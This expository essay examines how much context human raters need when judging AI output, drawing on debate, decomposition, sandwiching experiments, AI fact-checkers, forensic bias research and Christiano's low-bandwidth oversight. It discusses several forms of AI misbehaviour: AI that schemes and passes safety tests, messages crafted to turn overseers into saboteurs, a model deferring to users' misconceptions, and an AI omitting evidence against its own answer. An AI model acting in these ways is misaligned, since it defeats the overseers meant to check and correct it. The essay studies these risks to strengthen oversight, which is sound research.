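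Rewriting also relies on the rewriter to notice the missing context. To write "died in hospital" instead of "died", the rewriter must have noticed that the table counts only hospital deaths. If the AI that made the original mistake also rewrites the sentence, it may repeat the mistake in clearer language. A rater who sees only the rewrite then has less reason to suspect that context is missing than one who sees an unexplained "she".

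### An early large test: summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a large scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. The researchers estimate that data from people who had to read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

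For context, the model received its own summaries of earlier parts of the book along with each new passage, but this was not always enough. In one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only one passage from the chapter and wrote that he had proposed marriage.

Such errors were hard to catch later because raters were instructed to judge each summary against the text the model had received for that step, not against the book. Once "marriage" is in a lower summary, a higher summary that mentions a proposal is faithful to its input, and a rater who follows the instructions should approve it.

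For the final test, people read 40 popular new books and rated summaries of them from one to seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, levels that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, and its whole-book summaries scored lower than its summaries at any lower level. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. They add that a book summary can also miss a major theme without any error at the lower levels. If resentment between two characters grows through many small details, each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, which leaves the resentment out of the book summary.

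Current AI models can take in a whole book at once, so they no longer need it split into parts, but the people who check their summaries still can't read a book in a few minutes.

### When correct parts make a wrong whole

Even if raters judge every part correctly, the combination can be wrong. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of an AI-written biography of "Dick Hanley", who appears to have been born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the date of death to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every fact, so a method that checks facts one at a time gives the biography a perfect score. When Chiang and Lee required all the facts to fit the same person, the scores of two models' biographies were 8% to 16% lower. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond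 Atomic Facts*, found that checking facts one at a time has a similar weakness when true statements are arranged in a misleading order.

The answers to the smaller questions can also share a source of error. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI is safe to release. People would have to combine many results into one estimate of the probability that the new AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own.

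They see two obstacles to splitting up that task. The first is that some parts will still need difficult judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving small model reveals about the new one. Experts may disagree about this even with all the evidence in front of them, so more context won't settle it.

The other obstacle is correlated error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new AI isn't scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten rely on the same assumption about what drives the AI's behaviour.

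Some illustrative numbers show how much weaker. Suppose that the AI is equally likely at the start to be scheming or honest, and that each of ten papers reports a test that an honest AI always passes. If the paper's assumption holds, a scheming AI passes half the time. There is a 10% chance that the assumption doesn't hold, in which case the test is useless and every AI passes. A rater who judges one paper correctly will conclude that a scheming AI had a 55% chance of passing its test (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The new AI passes all ten.

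| How the ten papers are related | Chance that a scheming AI passes all ten | Probability that the new AI is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own assumption, independent of the others | 0.55^10 ≈ 0.25% | about 0.25% |
| All share one assumption | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 10% | about 9% |

Multiplying the ten correct judgments together underestimates the risk by a factor of about 36. Ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change the true risk, just as more jurors don't help when they all rely on the same evidence. A rater who sees only one paper can't discover the problem, because the assumption is a modest weakness in each paper and the rater doesn't know that the other nine share it.

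Some shared assumptions, such as the use of the same technique, are easy to spot. Others are harder to spot because copies of one AI share the same training and human reviewers share biases. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the combination, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, don't deal adequately with correlated uncertainty. The problem is smaller for the drug summary, where a developer could ask directly whether several claims rest on the same table.

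They still think decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, even if some parts remain hard. How often that holds for safety research is an open question. They propose testing decomposition on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and where errors in different parts are correlated in complicated ways. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, and scoring these by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would then have fewer parts to combine and more time to read each one.

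## Does it help if the judge can ask questions?

A rater who judges one part of a split question, or reads a finished debate, depends on someone else to supply the right context. Interactive judging gives raters some control because they can ask for the context they need.

### A debate lost to a misunderstanding

Irving and Askell tried interactive judging after one of their own experiments went wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they describe informal debates in which two computer science experts argued before a lay judge and one of the experts lied. One debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve efficiently, and BPP contains those it can solve efficiently if it may make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer.

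Irving and Askell worried that hesitation or tone of voice might give the liar away, so the debaters wrote out the whole debate with very little input from the lay judge in the room, and several other lay judges read the transcript. Even the judge in the room picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know about it because the judge had said so little.

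In the next debate, a judge could comment and ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The judge asked what this meant and checked the answer with a small example. The judge also asked whether the computer had to be fast for every circuit or only on average. It had to be fast for every one, so someone who assumed the average without asking would have been judging a different question.

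The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. The honest debater replied that one of its steps broke the rule of quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. All the judges identified the liar, including those who only read the transcript. This was a single debate on a new question, so it can't show that the judge's questions led to this result, and Irving and Askell present it only as an example. In Khan's debates about short stories, judges who could intervene were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate, perhaps because a question about a story is harder to misunderstand.

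A judge's questions also give information to whoever answers them. Suppose a rater with the hospital table asks an AI, "So 20 patients on the drug had died by the end of the trial?" The rater may only want to confirm a number, but the question reveals a false assumption. An honest AI that knows about the later deaths can correct it.

But people mostly ask about gaps they already suspect. A rater who assumes the table covers the whole trial is more likely to ask whether 20 is half of 40, and a truthful "yes" doesn't correct the false assumption. The half-informed readers in Gehlbach's experiment felt adequately informed, so they would have had little reason to ask for more.

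### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI by questioning it. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's knowledge falls between the participants' and the experts'. The participants work without expert help, and their answers are then checked against the experts' answers. This study used existing answer keys instead of experts.

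One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Another group answered questions about the short stories in QuALITY, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then 100 more without it. They could ask the chatbot anything but could not search the web. The chatbot was an Anthropic model that is now long out of date.

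| Who answered | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The table leaves out one person from each group, who had done better unaided than the model. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. Unlike raters in real oversight work, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy hardly rose between the first and second halves of the task.

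The model's help affected confidence differently in the two tasks. On the exam questions, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underrating their accuracy to overrating it. The group's most confident verdicts, which the voting method rated 99% likely to be correct, were right only 81% of the time. On the reading questions, average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, much closer to the true accuracy of 77%. This is probably because people could check the model's claims against the story, whereas on the exam questions they could rely only on their own knowledge.

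Participants developed some sensible ways of questioning the model. On the reading questions, they asked for a quote containing the answer, then looked for it in the story. On the exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking which answer was right, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

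The model was polite and readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also went along with participants' misunderstandings. In the failed expert debate, the honest debater would have corrected the judge if the judge had spoken up, but here people did speak up, and the model sometimes failed to correct them. Interaction therefore exposes a false assumption only if the other party is willing to challenge it. A rater who wrongly assumes that the drug halved deaths and asks a deferential AI why may get a list of plausible reasons instead of a correction.

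### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People may have done better with the model even without questioning it skilfully. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

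Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. The pattern doesn't prove this, since harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could explain most of the improvement. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random among four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. If they accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they score

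0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

This is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. If so, the strategy would have scored somewhat lower, and good questioning may have made up the difference. The explanation also doesn't apply to the reading questions, where the length of the conversation had no clear relation to accuracy. People rarely knew those answers in advance because they hadn't had time to read the story.

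Deferring to the model helps only as long as people can answer some questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a more capable model gets 95% of the questions right, including every question that people can answer. People who answer what they know and defer on the rest will also score 95%, but they will have approved all of the model's mistakes. If they are sometimes wrong about what they think they know, they will do worse than the model. A developer who trains an AI on such verdicts will reward whatever answers it gives to the questions where it most needs correction.

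### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions by giving a probability for each answer, both before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Their instructions recommended the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking for facts first and looking for contradictions. Half of the 192 also read an argument for each answer before the chat.

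Chatting raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% people would have scored by accepting the model's original answer every time. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a reliable difference overall. When the model had been wrong, though, those who had read both were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result agrees with Kenton's finding that judges notice an AI's wrong answers more often in a debate.

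People had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. After the chat, the odds they gave to its answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 on average if it was right and 2.2 if it was wrong. They reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the correct answer and supported it. In 40, people had noticed the model contradict itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

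The second experiment gave people more time and an independent source of information. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, revised their estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received six questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. One Lojban problem, for example, came with a suggestion to look up the two words that differed between the possible translations.

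| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's suggested questions | 73% |
| People with web research only | 73% |

People spent roughly 16 hours on research but did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The suggested questions didn't help. Experts reviewed the ones for the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The last group in the table had just ten people, who weren't randomly assigned. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, so a good researcher could evidently find many of the answers online.

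People's confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. In their written explanations, many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One person who was given a wrong answer concluded that it must be right, and reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Searching for contrary evidence should not raise average confidence in wrong answers, even though finding none can be a good reason to become more confident in a particular answer. Suppose a rater starts at 75% confidence, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Confidence should rise to 83% if the search finds nothing and drop to 27% if it finds contrary evidence. Averaged over all the wrong answers, it should fall to about 60%. Among Recchia's participants, average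 confidence in wrong answers rose. With only 12 wrong answers, this might partly reflect a few topics where the web is misleading, but it fits the researchers' explanation that people looked for support and gave it too much weight. Confidence also rose among participants who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

### Which kinds of AI help make raters more accurate?

An AI can do the search for the rater and show what it found. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and they could search the web themselves. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

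The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average rater. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

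The researchers then tested nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to raters, with different raters for each, and a group with no help. These are some of the results for the 280 hard sentences:

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
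| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures.) Search results with quotes were the only help that reliably raised overall accuracy. They helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a fact-checker that draws the wrong conclusion may still have found useful evidence. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made raters follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Many showed over-reliance, accepting the AI's mistake on a sentence they would have judged correctly by themselves. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning.

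Two other displays made no reliable difference. Search results without selected quotes gave raters a lot to read, and they spent longer on each sentence than with any other display. The other display showed two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Raters did not rely on it too much, but it didn't make them more accurate. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI had no training in arguing both sides and that the amount of text may have put raters off.

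In a separate test, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them when offered a bonus for accuracy. They did much worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers collected more ratings with the search results and quotes, and again used the fact-checker's verdicts for the easier sentences. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since earlier participants could return for this round.

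Practice seems to have mattered later. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The search results and quotes no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Experienced raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, which would leave the quotes with little to add. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were still right only about 60% of the time, so following them would now reduce a rater's accuracy by more than before. A developer who tests an aid on new raters therefore needs to test it again after they have gained experience.

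### Who chooses the added context?

These designs differ in who decides what the rater sees next. In Bowman's experiment and the quantum debate, the judge decided by asking questions, and Recchia's freelancers decided by choosing what to search for. Judges can pursue whatever seems doubtful to them, which protects them from an AI that tries to change the subject. But they can miss problems they don't think to look for, and a judge who already trusts the AI may stop looking too soon. In the drug example, the rater could request the page on later deaths at any time but may never think to do so.

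When the AI chooses the evidence, the judge doesn't have to suspect that something is missing. But the AI's selection may have the same flaw as its answer. If the answer fails to account for the table stopping at discharge, the AI will quote the hospital deaths and leave out the later ones. DeepMind's software allowed only word-for-word quotes from web pages, which prevents invented evidence but not omissions. The fact-checker was also checking sentences from an earlier chatbot, and the researchers had trained it on examples of careful fact-checking by people. An AI that selects evidence for its own answer may be less impartial.

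A neutral record is material selected by a fixed rule, such as an agent's complete log or the outcome of a purchase, so its contents don't depend on the judge's expectations or the AI's interests. A short record can work very well, as when shoppers learned whether their new television met their needs. With a long one, the judge has to find the important part. DeepMind's unselected search results came close to a neutral record, although the AI had written the search queries, and they took raters the most time without making them more accurate. The rule can also leave out information, such as the definitions of a table's columns.

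A developer could combine these approaches by using a fixed rule to attach the definition of every figure and an AI to point to relevant pages, including any that count against the claim. The rating form could then ask, "Which deaths does this table count?" before it asks for a verdict. A rater who answers "all deaths during the trial" would reveal a false assumption without having to suspect it. The judge in the first expert debate never had that chance. Someone who knows the correct answer, or software that can look it up, would still have to check the reply and correct it.

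## When is it better to show the judge less?

Information shown to a rater can also lead them to the wrong judgment. Forensic researchers have studied this closely, since they can give an examiner the same fingerprints twice with a different account of the case each time.

### Fingerprint experts who changed their minds

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the case to an innocent man. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this well-known mistake to test five fingerprint experts who averaged 17 years of experience. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. The pair actually came from one of the expert's own cases, and the expert had declared it a match about five years earlier. The experts had agreed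 months before to be tested without notice, so they took this for normal work. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the FBI story.

Three of the five now said the prints did not match, and a fourth said there was too little information to decide. Only one repeated the original verdict. Two other experts, who had not heard the story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Examiners sometimes change their minds without prompting. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months without giving them any story about the prints. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches, and most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive". If each of Dror's five experts had an 11% chance of dropping a match anyway, the chance that four or more would do so is less than one in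 a thousand. Their prints may have been harder and the gap was longer, but even if each had a 30% chance, the probability would be only about 3%. The story therefore probably had an effect, though five people are too few to measure it. The story was also unusual, because few examiners are ever told that the FBI has already got the answer wrong.

The evidence for milder hints is weaker. Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, had six experts re-examine fingerprints from their old cases, some with added details such as a confession and some without. The experts changed six of 48 verdicts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that these same experts changed 17% of their verdicts when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. If half of the 48 trials included such a hint, the experts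 changed four of 24 verdicts with a hint and two of 24 without one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In another experiment, context made experts more cautious. In *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked fingerprint specialists to check conclusions that seemed to come from a colleague. In one group, an internationally known expert presented the conclusions as his own. Specialists given this context reached fewer definite conclusions than a control group, and also fewer wrong ones. Laypeople in a similar experiment, however, tended to make mistakes, especially when the prompt pointed to a wrong answer.

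Still, evidence for the general finding extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. The bias has the most influence when evidence is unclear. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, emotional details of a crime made students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. If AI raters are similar, irrelevant context will mostly harm their judgments of borderline items.

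### Why relevant facts can still do harm

Forensic scientists have long argued over whether to hide information such as a confession from a fingerprint examiner, even though a confession is real evidence about who left the print. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) reports that some laboratories withhold information that is not "task relevant", while critics reply that context makes decisions more accurate. It also describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence as a match, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

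Even a relevant fact does harm if two people count it separately. Suppose the odds that the suspect left the print start out even, the similarity of the prints multiplies them by 10, and a confession multiplies them by five. A jury that hears both should arrive at odds of 50 to 1. If the examiner knew about the confession and let it strengthen the report, the report already includes the factor of five for the confession. The jury then multiplies by five again and arrives at 250 to 1. If the confession is false, the examiner's report seems to confirm it independently.

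The same thing happens when a second rater sees the first rater's verdict. Two approvals gathered this way may provide only a little more evidence than one, even if the developer counts them as two.

### Recording a verdict before seeing more

Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first studies only the print from the crime scene, and records its features and whether it is clear enough to use. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, compares the two and records a conclusion. Any further information comes last, if at all. The examiner may revise an earlier record, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change.

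A fingerprint examiner has to see both prints to compare them, but the suspect's print can influence what the examiner sees in a smudged mark. The examiner therefore records the mark's features before seeing the suspect's print. This prevents the examiner from later finding features in the mark because the suspect's print has them. The recorded features may still be wrong, since Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) report that examiners are inconsistent even in their first perception of a print, before any comparison.

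A developer could do the same with the drug summary. The rater would first read the table and write down how many deaths it lists and which deaths it counts. The rater would then see the AI's sentence and judge whether the table supports it. A rater who sees "the drug halved deaths" first may read the table looking for a number that is half of another.

### Questions too small to contain a manipulation

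Misleading context can also be deliberate. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano considers how an AI system could remain safe if some messages, which he calls attacks, can turn a cooperative overseer into an uncooperative one. An attack might be a clever argument that persuades the overseer to sabotage the work. Adding overseers does not help if they all read the same argument.

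Christiano's proposal, now known as low-bandwidth oversight, is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so that no overseer sees the whole question. The pieces must be simple enough for people to test in advance whether any of them is dangerous. Christiano estimates that ten people could write about two million test questions a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Their work would therefore be equivalent to checking roughly 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe with an overseer limited to that many possible questions, unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases.

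He measures the complexity of a question by how rarely it would come up:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a person making up questions at random would produce Q. He assumes that half of the time this person takes a part of some larger question. A part of an N-part question is then simpler than the whole if someone who saw only that part would have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing the whole. With 16 parts, that is 1 in 32. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. The method is therefore secure only because it removes context.

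The overseer loses some abilities this way. People who know French often can't explain how they translate a sentence, so they can't divide the work into tiny steps. Christiano accepts that no translator would see the whole sentence and that the translation would get worse. If the work is divided far enough, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. It would have to learn to use outside sources such as dictionaries and human experts, which brings back some of the risk.

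Harmless pieces can also add up to something harmful. One overseer might answer "What does the user want?" and another "What would best achieve that?" Neither has done anything wrong, but the system now pursues a rough description of the user's wishes and no longer checks with the user. Christiano considers this problem unsolved. He also leaves open whether such limited overseers could solve every kind of problem together, and his figures for safe and unsafe input sizes are guesses. Ought's judges of film reviews saw much longer inputs than he proposes and were still often wrong.

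A rater who sees only "Is 20 half of 40?" is hard to manipulate but can't notice the later deaths. A milder version is to show raters the AI's evidence but hide its arguments and verdict, which avoids some of the deference DeepMind found among its fact-checkers.

### When the question is about the quote

It can be better to show the judge less when the question is whether a particular piece of evidence supports a claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and backs each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Raters saw the answer, the quote and the page's title, but not its address. The researchers wanted them to judge the evidence "in isolation" and told them not to search the web. An answer counted as supported only if the quote was enough to convince the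 rater that the whole answer was true.

One question asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that Castleford has such a team. The answer is right, but the quote mentions neither the county nor the river, and raters marked the answer as unsupported. A rater who had opened the page or looked at a map might have approved it and so rewarded the AI for evidence it had not given. Hiding the rest of the page was sound here because raters were judging whether the quote alone would convince a reader.

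The design becomes unsound when a developer treats "supported" as "true". Menick and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models to repeat common falsehoods. Raters who saw the quotes found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw a list of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotes, found only 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers therefore passed the first test but failed the second. The model had scored 21.2% on the second test before it learned to quote, so learning to give evidence hardly made it more truthful.

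In one case, GopherCite said that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan. In another, it said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books and quoted a text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest they knew these claims were not literally true, so a different source address would hardly have helped. They were answering the question they had been asked. The format also favoured such answers, because few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings and a truthful answer therefore had little to quote.

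Selective quotation is harder to notice. A quote from a real study can fully support a claim even if several later studies failed to repeat the result. Raters had instructions to assume that Wikipedia, the source of much of the evidence, was always correct. The reward model also saw only the quote, so neither the raters nor the model could penalise a misleading choice of source. Menick and colleagues suggest adding an opponent, as in debate, who looks for quotes against the claim. Whether a quote supports a claim is a good question to ask if someone else checks whether the source is reliable and what it leaves out.

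### Less to read

Reading takes time, as the translation studies showed, and people may also use a long document badly. Rieu, Loibl and Leuders (2024), in *How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy*, cite consumer research in which people's judgments first improve as they get more information and then get worse. They also cite evidence that people with unlimited information gain more confidence than accuracy.

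Their own experiment tested whether a limit makes people choose better, using 81 trainee teachers with no experience of diagnosing pupils' misunderstandings of decimals. A simulated pupil might say that 1.74 is less than 1.312. The pupil may be comparing 74 with 312, or ignoring the decimal point and comparing 174 with 1,312. To find out, the trainees could look at the pupil's answers to further problems, offered in groups of four. Only two of the four helped to separate the explanations. In one condition trainees could open as many answers as they liked, and in the other only one per group.

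| | No limit | One per group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems opened per pupil | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Share that were relevant | 56% | 68% |
| Time per problem | 19 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses | 54% | 54% |

The limit made trainees more selective but no more accurate, although the paper's abstract suggests that better selection helped. One likely reason is that, although a larger share of the answers they saw were relevant, they saw only about one relevant answer per pupil, compared with about three for trainees with no limit. The limit also made almost no difference to a common mistake, which was to consider only one explanation at the start and keep it to the end. Trainees did this in nearly half of all diagnoses, and those diagnoses were right 44% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

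On the other hand, the trainees did equally well with less than a quarter of the material. A developer can use the time this saves to get verdicts from more raters. Suppose a rater with one page takes a minute and is right 80% of the time, and a rater with the whole report takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time. Five raters can each judge the page in the same total time as one rater judging the report. A majority of the five will be right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but still only 80% of the time if the errors come from something the page leaves out, as with jurors who share the same evidence.

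### A test for what to show

These cases suggest that raters should see context that would change the correct answer, but not context that would change only their own answer. The correct answer is the one a careful, unbiased rater would give to the exact question on the form. For the question "Is it accurate that the drug halved deaths?", this test sorts some possible context as follows.

| Context | Changes the correct answer? | Changes the rater's answer? | What to do |
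|---|---|---|---|
| The definition of the "deaths" column | Yes | Yes | Show it |
| A follow-up table that raters tend to skip | Yes | Often not | Show it and ask about it |
| Another rater's verdict | No | Yes | Withhold it |
| The list of hospitals in the trial | No | No | Leave it out to save time |

Whether to show the judge less depends on what the question asks. A web page's address can help a rater judge whether a claim is true, but not whether a quote supports it. A confession is relevant to a jury deciding who left a fingerprint, but not to an examiner reporting how similar two prints are. A developer therefore has to establish what the verdict will be used for before deciding what to show the rater.

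Some context can both inform a rater and bias them. A drug company's funding of a trial is a fair reason to look harder at how the trial counted deaths, but it may also lead a suspicious rater to reject a claim about those deaths regardless of the trial's data. An AI's argument can similarly mix a decisive fact with a lot of persuasion. A developer can try to separate the two, for example by showing the rater the page that the AI cites without the AI's commentary.

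### Using the test when nobody knows the answer

The test seems to require the correct answer, which is what the developer hired the rater to find. The developer could instead try the context on similar items that experts have already settled, and see whether raters become more accurate. The result may not carry over to new kinds of items, and work that no expert can judge may have no settled items to use.

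Another way is to divide the roles. In a forensic laboratory, a manager can read the whole case file and pass on only what the examiner's question requires. The manager only needs to know what kind of information could bear on whether the prints match. An AI company could give this job to someone who doesn't rate the items. The AI under review shouldn't do it, since it would gain from leaving out whatever counts against its answer. A human manager can also make mistakes, such as dropping the follow-up table because the sentence seems to be about the hospital.

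Staged disclosure, which applies sequential unmasking to ratings, makes such mistakes easier to find. The rater gives a verdict on the basic material, receives one more piece of context, and gives a second verdict with a reason. The context was necessary if the verdict changed because the rater learned that the table stops at discharge, but it should have stayed hidden if the verdict changed because the rater learned which company built the AI. Suppose 60 of 1,000 verdicts change after raters see a certain kind of context. Experts could review just those 60 to learn whether the changes were mostly corrections or mostly new mistakes. They should also check some of the unchanged verdicts, because a rater can make the same error at both stages.

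The main drawback of staged disclosure is that people tend to stand by what they have already said, as most of Gehlbach's half-informed readers did. This can make context look less important than it is. A developer can measure this effect by giving a second group all the context from the start and comparing its verdicts with the first group's final ones. Having raters record only observations at first may also help, because they then have no opinion to defend.

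Staging only partly protects against the kind of attack Christiano describes, because a rater who has read the message may also write a convincing reason for the new verdict. But the developer still has the verdict the rater gave before seeing the message, and can ask someone who has not read the message to recheck the evidence.
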